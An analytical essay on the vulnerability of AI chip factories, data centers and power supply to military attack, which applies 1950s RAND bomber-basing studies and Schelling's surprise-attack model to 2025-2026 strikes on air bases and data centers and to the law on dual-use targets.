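# AI data centers, chip factories and power supply as fixed military targets

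## What AI runs on, and what it means for a target to be vulnerable

Artificial intelligence depends on a small number of large sites: the factories that make its chips, the data centers that house them, and the power plants and cables that serve those data centers. These are fixed targets, meaning that they cannot move and an attacker can know their locations in advance. Fixed targets were already a concern in the 1950s, when the United States kept most of its nuclear bombers on airfields whose positions the Soviet Union knew. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, warned that a surprise attack could destroy many of the bombers on the ground.

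Like those airfields, a modern AI campus is a large target at a known location, and it cannot be moved when a crisis begins. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the computing hardware at the biggest site it tracks can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), by researchers at the Washington think tank Brookings.

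AI may have left the countries that rely on it as exposed to a first strike as American bombers once seemed to be. Whether it has depends partly on what AI physically needs to keep working and partly on what strategists mean when they call a force vulnerable.

### From chip factory to user

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few other companies design AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most of them send their designs to be made in a fab, a factory that makes computer chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from the fabs of one company, TSMC, and most of those fabs are in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines that etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and its only supplier of the most advanced kind is ASML in the Netherlands.

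Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that a finished chip includes logic, which does the computing, and high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it to the logic at high speed. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of this memory. They ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the logic in one package. Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, which in late 2025 was probably memory production.

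The chips then go to a data center. Epoch AI counts a group of nearby buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run AI hardware, with a rough limit of ten kilometers between them, so a single site can be widely spread out. The chips sit close together in racks so that they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a common Nvidia rack that is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. A gigawatt could power at most about 10,000 of these racks, or some 720,000 chips.

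AI data centers get electricity from the public grid, from power plants beside the data center (called on-site generation or behind-the-meter power), or from both. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says data centers are turning to on-site gas turbines because grid connections are scarce. Operators keep diesel generators and uninterruptible power supplies for power interruptions, according to a 2026 article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

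Nearly all the power that goes into the chips becomes heat. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it outdoors to chillers or cooling towers. This equipment is bulky and has to stand in the open air, so anyone with satellite images can identify it.

The last link is the network that connects the data center to its users. About a billion people used ChatGPT every week by June 2026. Distance seems to matter little for text. Epoch AI calculated that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model of late 2025 took around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Brookings treats answering queries as sensitive to delay, which would favor sites near users. That view is reasonable for self-driving cars or video games, where milliseconds matter.

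AI data centers are used for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model, and for a recent leading model it takes around 10²⁶ calculations, by Ostrovsky's figures. Inference runs the finished model for tasks such as answering a question, and takes something like 100 trillion calculations per reply. Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and people can copy that file like any other.

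Losing some links in this chain takes effect sooner than losing others. A data center that loses its electricity stops when its backup power runs out, while one that loses its supply of new chips keeps running on the chips it has. Even if a fire destroys every server in the building, the model survives if someone has kept a copy of its weights elsewhere.

### Striking first and striking second

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's means of fighting back before they can be used. Second-strike capability means having forces that can survive such an attack and retaliate. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) complained that most writers of his day confused the two. They saw that each side had plenty of hydrogen bombs and concluded that nobody would dare to start a war. He thought the number of bombs meant little, because deterrence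 depends on the forces that would survive a first strike, and one obsolete bomber with an outdated atomic bomb might destroy a great many modern aircraft on the ground.

Wohlstetter set six hurdles for that remaining force, and it must clear all of them. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's defenses, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has sheltered them. A missile submarine, for example, is very good at surviving, but Wohlstetter worried that the order to fire might never reach it.

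The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. He also explained why exposed forces endanger the other side as well as their owner. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each knows that the other may shoot out of fear and that whoever shoots first has the advantage.

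Schelling turned this into a small game, which he had worked out in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for RAND. Let peace be worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth *h*, which is less than 1, and suffering one costs the same amount, −*h*. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Now suppose there is a probability *P* that the other side will attack when it has no good reason to, through error or panic or because someone misjudged what it wants. Then:

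- waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*
- attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*

Waiting is the better choice only while *P* is less than 1 − *h*. In Schelling's own example *h* is 0.5, so attacking makes sense only if a side puts the chance of an unprovoked attack by the other above 50 percent. If *h* rises to 0.9, because a surprise attack would now disarm the victim almost completely, a fear of just over 10 percent is enough. If *h* falls to 0.1, because both sides have forces that can survive an attack, the threshold rises to 90 percent. Neither side in this game prefers war to peace, but vulnerability lowers the amount of suspicion needed to start a war, and suspicion rises in a crisis.

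In Schelling's first model, players who calculate coolly and know the odds both wait below the threshold, where fear of the other's fear adds nothing. Above it both attack, even if only one had good reason to worry, because the other can see the attack coming. Schelling did not find the popular spiral, in which each side's fear gradually feeds the other's until somebody fires, until he assumed that people shoot from nervousness and that nervousness is contagious. Real governments in a crisis probably fall somewhere between the two models.

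Schelling concluded from this that the United States should be glad if Soviet missile submarines were as hard to destroy as its own, because an opponent that does not fear losing its forces has no need to use them in a hurry.

How much of this applies to data centers is debatable. A bomber can escape destruction by taking off and can then attack. A data center can do neither, so its owner cannot save it by "using" it early. The temptation to strike first returns if a country's armed forces come to rely so heavily on AI that losing the data centers would cripple them. An attack on computing power would then be a counterforce attack (one aimed at military capability) as well as a countervalue attack (one aimed at what a society values, such as its economy). A country might also be tempted to attack if it fears that its rival is about to train a system that would give the rival a lasting advantage.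 That would be a preventive strike, meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

### Soft and hard targets

Whether a first strike can succeed depends a good deal on how sturdy its targets are. Soft targets are ordinary buildings and equipment, while hard targets are built or buried to withstand blast. Wohlstetter calculated how much shelters would protect a city of 900,000 people spread over 40 square miles. Without shelters, five half-megaton weapons that landed on average within two miles of their aiming points could be expected to kill half the people. To do the same, the attacker would need about 60 such weapons if the shelters could resist a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, and might need more than a thousand if they were deep in rock.

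Hardness therefore depends on the weapon and its accuracy. Schelling pointed out that a missile that misses by two or three miles is good enough against a large city, but an attacker may have to fire several at a weapon in a concrete shelter before one lands close enough. Greater accuracy reduces the protection that concrete gives. Data centers are relatively soft targets. They look like warehouses from the outside, and Brookings describes them as often physically vulnerable and costly to conceal.

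### Backups that fail together

An operator who cannot make one power supply indestructible can install several. Suppose a data center has three backups that fail independently, each 1 percent of the time when needed. All three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or once in a million. But if every failure comes from a shared cause, such as a flood that disables all three, they fail together once in a hundred cases, and the second and third backups add no protection.

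Real systems usually fall between these two cases, though closer to the bad one than intuition suggests. If one failure in every hundred comes from a shared source and the rest are independent, the chance of losing all three is about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the chance that simple multiplication gives.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event disables several backups at once. Analysts using the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, a 2007 manual for nuclear plants, look for two or more components that fail or degrade close enough together in time to put the system's task in doubt. They also look for a single cause and a mechanism that couples the components. Designers miss the coupling. Two generators from different makers can still fail together if both are in the same basement.

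The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had several layers of backup in 2011. An earthquake cut off all its outside power, and the tsunami that followed submerged the backup supplies and the electrical distribution equipment, according to Power Magazine's *EPRI Report Examines Technical Factors Leading to Cooling Loss at Fukushima*. An engineer at the International Atomic Energy Agency says in the agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* that the diesel generators "were drowned", and the water reached some of the emergency batteries too.

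An enemy is worse than a tsunami in this respect, because an enemy can choose to make the failures coincide. Some of Wohlstetter's contemporaries thought that bases scattered across several countries would be hard to attack at the same moment. Wohlstetter answered that missile flight times are easy to calculate, so an attacker could time the launches to hit Okinawa, Britain and California almost together. Multiplying small probabilities is a sound way to estimate the risk of chance failures, but it can understate the risk from an enemy who plans them.

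### Protecting a site, and replacing it

Besides active defense, which means stopping the attacking weapon with interceptors or jamming, for example, an owner can protect a fixed asset in three ways. Hardening makes the site physically harder to destroy, through shelters, reinforcement or burial. Dispersal splits a capability among many sites so that no single loss ends it. Concealment, which includes moving things around and building decoys, keeps an attacker from knowing where the capability is. Military lists use slightly finer categories. The *Team 2 Passive Air and Missile Defense Final Report* (2024), a study of how US forces could withstand air and missile attack, has separate headings for mobility, deception and resiliency.

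Schelling observed that Chicago cannot be hidden or buried in a blast-proof cavern, while bombers and missiles can be effectively hidden, dispersed and sheltered. A gigawatt campus resembles both. It has the bulk and power demand of a city, but its machines could in principle be put underground or divided among many sites.

A fourth consideration is reconstitution time, how long it takes to restore a destroyed capability, which varies enormously along the chain. Restoring a model's weights means copying a file, provided that a copy survives somewhere else. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Ostrovsky cites a 140-megawatt site that xAI brought online in 122 days. Rebuilding after an attack could take longer than these peacetime figures suggest, because the builder would be ordering chips that were already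 in short supply, possibly alongside everyone else who had lost a data center. But a damaged site may keep its land, its grid connection and some of its buildings, and need much less than a full rebuild.

How much a delay matters depends on what the attacker wants. In a war that lasts six weeks, a data center that takes eighteen months to restore is out of use until after the war ends. If a government wants to keep a rival from ever building a certain kind of AI, the strike may only delay the rival by eighteen months, and the rival is likely to rebuild somewhere harder to hit.

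## The 1950s air-base studies and the test they set

In the summer of 1951, US Air Force headquarters staff asked RAND a set of questions about the Air Force's bombers. Albert Wohlstetter worked on the questions with Fred Hoffman, R. J. Lutz and Henry Rowen. Their main report was *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (RAND R-266, 1954). They set out to compare base locations and ended up comparing how many bombers would survive a Soviet attack under each arrangement.

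### Four ways to reach the Soviet Union

The B-47, which made up most of the bomber force, could carry an atomic bomb about 1,750 nautical miles and fly home without refueling. Soviet industrial targets lay between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force therefore planned to fly most of its 1,600 or so B-47s from their 30 peacetime bases in the United States to about 70 bases nearer the Soviet Union when a war began.

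Judged only by distance to the target, this plan is sensible because tankers are expensive. A B-47 force that depended on them would cost three times as much to operate at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, and ten times as much at 5,200. But Wohlstetter and colleagues also measured how far a base was from good places to enter Soviet air defenses, from its supplies in the United States, and from the airfields where Soviet bombers would start. A base close to its targets was also close to those airfields, and it usually had little radar warning.

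They compared four arrangements:

- Overseas operating bases. The bombers move close to the Soviet Union and return to the same bases between strikes.
- Intermediate operating bases. The bombers do the same from farther back, in places such as Labrador and Newfoundland.
- Air refueling. The bombers stay at bases in the United States, and tankers refuel them in flight.
- Ground refueling. The bombers stay at bases in the United States but land overseas for a few hours to take on fuel.

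Each arrangement had to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets, and the Soviet Union always struck first. The two sides then traded strikes, usually one for one. The analysts chose the cheapest routes and tactics for each arrangement, included the cost of suitable defenses, and assumed that Soviet planners would make the best use of their bombs against it. The Air Force had to buy a replacement in advance for each bomber that an attack would destroy on the ground, so the analysts could compare the cost of vulnerability with the cost of tankers and fuel.

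If the Soviet Union used 120 bombs against Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that flew the nuclear bombers, one mass raid could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers at bases in the United States. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of the aircraft away and the loss would fall below 20 percent. But 18 of the 30 American bases were so near the coasts or the Canadian border that they would have less than two hours' warning, and most overseas bases would have too little warning to evacuate at all.

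The table shows what three of the arrangements would cost over three years, in billions of dollars, according to Wohlstetter and colleagues. The number in brackets is how many B-47s the Air Force would have to buy to replace those lost on the ground. The analysts assumed in every case that the American bases had good warning.

| Soviet bombs aimed at the bomber force | Air refueling | Ground refueling | Overseas operating bases |
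|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40.1 (22) | 22.4 (40) | 32.5 (580) |
| 120 | 45.9 (256) | 26.4 (395) | 47.1 (1,500) |
| 240 | 63.7 (977) | 34.3 (913) | 64.4 (3,020) |

Against an attack with 30 bombs, overseas bases were a better buy than a fleet of tankers. Against 120 they were slightly worse, and more than half of the B-47s in that plan were there only to replace others. The bottom row puts the overseas bases at a greater disadvantage than the number of bombs suggests, because it also assumes that the Soviet Union can strike them twice for every American strike. Ground refueling was cheapest in every case. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a refueling base near Soviet territory, and Soviet planners would have trouble guessing which bases had aircraft on them.

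Moving the operating bases back part of the way did not help. Bases in Labrador and Newfoundland would cost $77.7 billion against the 120-bomb attack, because they were a long flight from the target and would get too little warning to evacuate.

The analysts also reversed the question and gave each arrangement the same $40 billion. Under the 120-bomb attack, the force that refueled on the ground destroyed 501 targets, the force based overseas 165 and the force that refueled in the air 88. The ground-refueling and overseas plans bought almost the same number of bombers, 3,787 and 3,767, so the two forces would have looked equal in a prewar count. But 1,950 of the overseas plan's bombers were replacements for aircraft lost on the ground, and only 1,000 flew at a time, too few to swamp the Soviet defenses.

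### Spreading out and repairing

Wohlstetter and colleagues also studied ways to protect bombers that stayed on their bases. Parking them far apart cut the expected loss from a 40-kiloton bomb from 80 percent to 22 percent, but a 320-kiloton bomb raised it to 70 percent. Spreading the force among more bases had a similar weakness, since the Soviet Union could build more bombs. Overseas, a package of radar, interceptors, local dispersal and blast protection raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived by 35 percent. The analysts still distrusted any defense that left the aircraft where an attacker expected to find them, because it would fail if Soviet stockpiles grew faster than assumed.

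The time a base needed to recover also mattered a lot, because each bombing campaign in the study consisted of only a handful of strikes. A blast could damage a bomber's control surfaces and bomb-bay doors without wrecking it. Bases did not stock many of those parts because they seldom wore out, so a lightly damaged bomber might be idle for weeks or months. With the parts on hand and a protected workshop, crews could fix it in a day or two, and doubling the stock of spares would add less than 1 percent to the cost of the whole system. Fallout could also close a base. With moderate contamination, people might have to wait four days before they could safely spend one full day there.

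### Surviving is not the same as striking back

By 1956 the Soviet Union had tested bombs in the megaton range and was building long-range bombers, so the bases in the United States no longer looked safe either. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (R-290, 1956) described the American force as "soft, relatively few, relatively undefended targets". To test it, a team of engineers, physicists, meteorologists and Air Force officers used maps to plan Soviet attacks, including the routes, altitudes and winds.

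In one of these exercises, set in 1961, 500 Soviet bombers flew fairly direct routes to the United States. The radar line across the far north detected them, on average, more than four hours before they could drop their bombs. About 120 got through. Most of the American bombers survived because they had time to leave, but only 12 percent of the force took off ready for combat. The rest needed fuel, crews, repairs or all three, and a second Soviet wave could attack the airfields where they had landed. The Soviet Union also had no reason to choose a route that gave so much warning. RAND calculated that by 1960 the newest Soviet bomber would have the range to fly around the end of the radar line and approach from the south.

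The war games that reassured American commanders had mostly left this possibility out. Their designers decided in advance how much warning the defenders would get, even though a clever attacker would try to reduce it.

RAND recommended about 50 measures, including better radar coverage to the south, faster evacuation, alternate airfields and shelters for bombers. Together they would cost about 5 percent of what the government already planned to spend on the bomber force and its defense. Buying more bombers, bases or interceptors would not by itself solve the problem at any affordable price.

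Some people thought the United States could avoid the problem by attacking first if war looked certain. RAND replied that an American government could not decide this quickly or in secret, and that intelligence would never be clear enough. The best answer anyone could hope for to "Are the Soviets going to attack us?" was "Perhaps." With a large, unprotected American force as its target, the Soviet Union could also win if, and only if, it struck first. Two years later, Schelling expressed the same worry algebraically in a game.

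### The argument goes public

Wohlstetter took the case to a wider audience in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in a shorter form in January 1959. In it he answered, among others, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that even someone with 10,000 missiles would have to be mad to attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers stood at ten different places, in shelters that would fail only if they were inside a bomb's crater. He put the chance that any one of them would survive such an attack at about one in a million.

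He also compared costs. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it. Even counting missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would spend about a dollar for every ten dollars' worth of bombers destroyed. Dispersing the bombers among more bases could not make up the difference, because an extra base cost more than an extra missile.

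The six hurdles for a retaliatory force are most useful for showing that a weapon can do well at one and badly at another. Wohlstetter thought that bombers on alert deep inside the United States would probably survive a bomber raid, but would do much worse against intercontinental missiles and very badly against missiles from submarines offshore. The small Minuteman missile, in a sheltered and dispersed site, would survive better, but it could carry fewer decoys to get past Soviet defenses. A government that spends most of its budget on making each weapon hard to hit can also afford fewer weapons, and a small number is easier to shoot down.

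Wohlstetter (1960), in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, concluded that retaliatory forces needed protection that works without any warning, and he listed mobility, concealment, extreme hardness and dispersal. He was responding to General Dale O. Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa and thought that widely scattered bases gave an attacker an impossible choice. If the Soviet Union hit the overseas bases first, it would alert the United States. If it timed its strikes to land together, the bases would see the missiles bound for America and fire back. Wohlstetter worked through the timetable for a simultaneous attack. A missile on a low path from Vladivostok to San Francisco would take about 24 minutes, and a radar in Alaska could detect it after 11. The Soviet Union would fire at Okinawa three minutes later. In those three minutes, the Americans would have to recognize the attack,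 decide to start a world war, send the order, launch, and cover the distance to Vladivostok.

### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force moved bombers back to the United States. Wohlstetter wrote that it decided early in the 1950s to recall many of them and to use overseas bases chiefly for refueling. RAND's influence on this decision is hard to judge. RAND had briefed the Air Staff and several commands at length, but the 1954 report acknowledged that the heavy bombers had always been meant to operate from the United States and that recent plans for some medium bombers already resembled the system it recommended.

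*Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, Vick and Ashby's 2021 history of RAND's research on the subject, says that in the United States the Air Force settled on early warning, interceptors, dispersal and keeping part of the bomber force on ground alert. In 1956 it planned to go from 29 American bomber bases to 55 by 1962 and hoped to keep a third of its bombers ready for combat. It did not rely on shelters for the bombers, although RAND had recommended them against missiles. Concrete protection became important later, with missile silos.

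Some of Wohlstetter's readers in the Air Force took his argument as a reason for a bigger force. Responding to the essay, Air Force magazine agreed that what counts is what would be left after an attack, and inferred that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming". RAND had been careful to separate the question of force size from that of protection. Its 1956 study took no position on how many bombers the country needed, and found that spending about 5 percent on protection was vital at every force size it examined.

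### Was the danger real?

Historians have objected that the Soviet Union could not have carried out the attack that RAND feared. Vick and Ashby note that in the early 1950s the Soviets were still years away from having enough nuclear weapons and suitable aircraft. Soviet missiles also arrived more slowly than expected. RAND's 1956 study used an Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would be producing intercontinental missiles in series by 1960 or 1961. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers.

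The RAND analysts had a reasonable defense, at least for the bases. They admitted in 1954 that they did not reliably know what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, so they tried attacks of several sizes. Ground refueling was the cheapest arrangement even against 30 bombs. Bases also take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a threat may be too late. But the results depend partly on the larger attacks. Against 30 bombs, the overseas bases would have been expensive but not disastrous, and the report might have attracted much less attention.

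Whether the Soviet Union *wanted* to attack is a separate question. The diplomat George Kennan considered the American worry about surprise attack obsessive. Wohlstetter answered that deterrence depends on comparing risks, and that Soviet leaders who faced defeat in a smaller war, or expected an American attack, might decide that striking first was less dangerous. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. His argument shows that a motive was possible, but not that one was likely. The bombing campaigns in R-266 provide no evidence on that question because each begins with a Soviet strike.

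The other historical objection is that the Air Force never intended to wait for the Soviets to attack first. *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, reports that General Curtis LeMay, who had built up Strategic Air Command, told a member of a government defense panel in 1957 that if he saw Soviet bombers gathering for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Vick and Ashby also report serious talk of preventive war in Washington, because of fears that the military balance was shifting in the Soviet Union's favor.

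If LeMay really intended to strike first when warned of a Soviet attack, RAND's calculations overstated how many American bombers an attack would have caught. But his plan required a president who agreed and unmistakable warning, which RAND thought the country would not get. It would also have given the Soviet Union more reason to fear an American attack, and therefore to strike sooner, which neither Schelling nor I would count as safety.

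### Russian bombers in the open, 2025

Aircraft on the ground have remained a common target. *Air Base Attacks and Defensive Counters* (Vick, 2015) counts at least 26 conflicts between 1914 and 2014 in which one side attacked the other's air bases. In the Second World War, American air attacks destroyed more than 18,000 Axis aircraft on the ground. In Vietnam, rockets and mortars destroyed or damaged about 1,600 US Air Force aircraft.

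On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which Russia had been using to fire cruise missiles at Ukraine and no longer makes.

Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia admitted that several aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister said Russia would repair the damaged planes. Part of the gap comes from counting aircraft hit rather than aircraft destroyed. Even by the American count, the attack was very effective for 117 small drones.

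The attack also showed a limit of the 1950s remedies. Distance and long-range radar protected American bombers because a Soviet raid had to cross thousands of miles to reach them. Ukraine's drones took off close to their targets, so distance and radar gave Russia little protection.

### Five conditions

The bomber studies and the Ukrainian attack together suggest five conditions an asset must meet to be exposed in the way that worried Wohlstetter.

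1. It is fixed, and an attacker knows where it is. The B-47s met this condition only while they were parked, which is why evacuation and short stops overseas helped them so much.
2. It is cheap to destroy relative to its worth. The attacker's bill has to include the weapons that miss, fail or meet a defense. Wohlstetter's estimate for an unprotected bomber squadron was about one dollar to ten.
3. Its loss matters within the conflict. Losing the bombers would have mattered within hours, because retaliation was their main purpose. Losing a factory might not matter until the army had used up its stocks.
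4. Its owner cannot restore it in time. What counts is reconstitution time measured against the length of the conflict. A bomber that needs a new bomb-bay door passes or fails this test depending on whether the door is in a nearby warehouse.
5. Its exposure gives someone a reason to strike first. An attacker may see a chance to disarm its opponent, or an owner may want to use the asset before losing it.

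An asset can meet the first four and not the fifth. Russia's bombers stood at known airfields, cost far more than the drones that hit them, and are very hard to replace. Losing them mattered somewhat less, since Russia kept firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine had a good reason to attack the bombers, but the war was already in its fourth year, and destroying them could not have disarmed Russia, which still had nuclear missiles on land and at sea that the drones could not reach.

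## Computing power as a military target and as an economic hostage

In RAND's bomber studies, the Soviet Union bombed American airfields, which is counterforce, and the United States bombed Soviet industry, which is closer to countervalue. A data center is much harder to classify than a bomber on a runway, and how the victim classifies it will affect how the victim responds.

### Why planners wanted to keep the two apart

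Countervalue targeting was easier and cheaper than counterforce and could be done with simpler weapons, according to *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The US Air Force preferred counterforce. General Nathan Twining, its chief of staff, argued in 1954 that it matters a great deal whether a country wins by depopulating its enemy or by disarming it.

Sparing cities also had a practical purpose. A government that has lost its airfields but still has its cities has something left to lose, and so a reason to stop fighting. Strategists called such cities hostages, because the threat to destroy them works only while they are still standing. In *The Alternatives to Total War*, the journalist Stewart Alsop described the problem facing the Pentagon in the early 1960s as whether there was any option between nuclear holocaust and surrender.

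In June 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, said that if the Soviet Union attacked NATO, the American goal should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". He hoped to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities in return. The public feared that talk of limited war would make nuclear weapons easier to use, and McNamara soon shifted his emphasis to "assured destruction", according to *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech* (2011). Under that doctrine each side needs just enough nuclear force to destroy the other as a society.

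Counterforce also strengthened the temptation to shoot first in Schelling's game, and it assumed that the victim could tell whether an attack was aimed at its forces or its cities. Many bases were close to cities, so a bomb on a base could have killed people in a nearby city.

### What commercial clouds did in the war with Iran

Computing power is a counterforce (military) target when it is used to select targets, process intelligence or run cyber operations, and a countervalue (civilian or economic) target when banks, hospitals and a large part of an economy run on it. In 2026 it was used for both purposes, sometimes by the same customers of the same company.

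When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and logistics software, which includes Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* cites a Washington Post report that the system helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Human analysts check its output when lives are at stake. In exercises, Maven cut the targeting process from 12 hours to less than a minute, and 20 people did work that had previously required 2,000.

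Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, and Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Pentagon's command networks use the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing companies.

None of this proves that the Amazon sites Iran struck in March were used for military work. When an American service member uses Claude, the computing usually happens in a secure Amazon cloud for secret government data, according to an article from Georgia Tech. The lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt write in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that US rules generally keep such data in the United States or on military premises. They found no public information that any army was using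 the Gulf sites. If one was, they thought it was more likely running AI close to the fighting than storing files.

Iran gave a counterforce reason for the attacks, citing the sites' supposed role in "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The visible effects were on civilians, who lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations read the attacks as a countervalue message, telling Axios for *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* that Iran was showing how many ways it had to raise the cost of fighting it. Iranian state media later threatened Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies by name, treating their undamaged property as a hostage.

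Military and civilian uses are harder to separate in a cloud than when a base sits beside a city. The base has a fence around it, whereas a military program and a hospital's records can run in the same data hall, and the operator can move either of them to other servers. Some clouds do keep them apart. Microsoft, for example, reserves certain regions (groups of data centers) for the Pentagon. Google's military customers use both isolated networks and its ordinary public cloud, according to The Intercept (2026). León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told the outlet that even providers may not know what a given data center supports. An attacker would know less than the provider, even with excellent satellite pictures.

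### Three cases

Destroying a cluster that only trains models gains the attacker time by delaying the victim's next model, but it changes nothing on the battlefield that day. Few people work at such a cluster, and nobody outside it loses a service.

The victim would still probably conclude that the attacker wanted to keep it permanently behind, and might respond to that aim more than to the damage. It could retaliate by destroying one of the attacker's own training clusters. But losing one cluster matters more to a country with two than to a country with twenty, and a country that is behind in AI might welcome the trade. Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*, asked whether a pre-emptive cyberattack on a Chinese data center training military AI would be an act of war, a necessary deterrent or a proportionate response. He found that the United States had no doctrine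 for answering this question.

Suppose an attacker strikes a cloud region shared by an army and a national payments system. If the army keeps copies of its software elsewhere, it may recover soon, while shops still can't take cards. The attacker can therefore be fairly sure of the economic damage but much less sure of the military gain. It would call the strike counterforce, but most of the victim's citizens would experience it as countervalue. If their government agrees with them, it may think itself entitled to hit the attacker's economy.

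Russia and Ukraine have tried limited retaliation against such targets. In the fall of 2026, Russia struck Ukrainian data centers and called the result a "forced digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox'*, 2026). From October 8, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers of the technology company Yandex, then one belonging to Russia's biggest bank and one serving its largest social network. President Zelensky said, "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt, *'We always respond in kind'*, 2026).

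A government can therefore retaliate in kind for an attack on its data centers, but the effects on Ukraine and Russia were far from equal. Ukraine had moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russia's policies and Western sanctions had concentrated Russia's systems at home, according to Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026). The Russian outages affected digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors. Some Russian courts also had to cancel or postpone hearings, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

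The strikes also had more than one plausible purpose. Zelensky presented them as retaliation. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) placed them in a wider campaign against Russia's economy. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* described them as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, and one of the sites housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. All three explanations may be true, and the damage would look the same whichever purpose mattered most to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years, so their exchange is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react to such a strike in peacetime.

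A military cluster on a base is easier to classify. Destroying it slows the victim's targeting or intelligence work until other computers take over. The victim would see this as an attack on its armed forces and could retaliate against a similar base. But if the cluster also processes missile warnings or carries orders to nuclear forces, its loss could look like the start of a disarming strike. An attacker who only wanted to slow drone operations may not know the cluster has these other roles.

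### What the law allows

The law of armed conflict has no category for dual-use objects. An object is either civilian, and protected, or a military objective, as Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of West Point explain in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but lawyers generally treat the definition as binding on everyone.

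A data center that stores intelligence or runs military AI easily passes the first half of the test, while one that holds only park rangers' personnel files does not. Lawyers disagree about cases in between. The Just Security analysis holds that a contract between Amazon and the military is not enough, because the building itself must serve the armed forces or be certain to do so. Alcala and Nasu think a contract for military use can be enough evidence of how an enemy intends to use a data center, so it might become a target before any soldier uses it.

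Legal experts also disagree about whether backups affect the lawfulness of attacking a data center. Alcala and Nasu write that destroying one server might offer no definite military advantage if the same data exists elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think there is still an advantage, though a smaller one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, holds that backups should not affect the assessment at all. Copying data to several sites therefore may or may not give each site more legal protection from attack.

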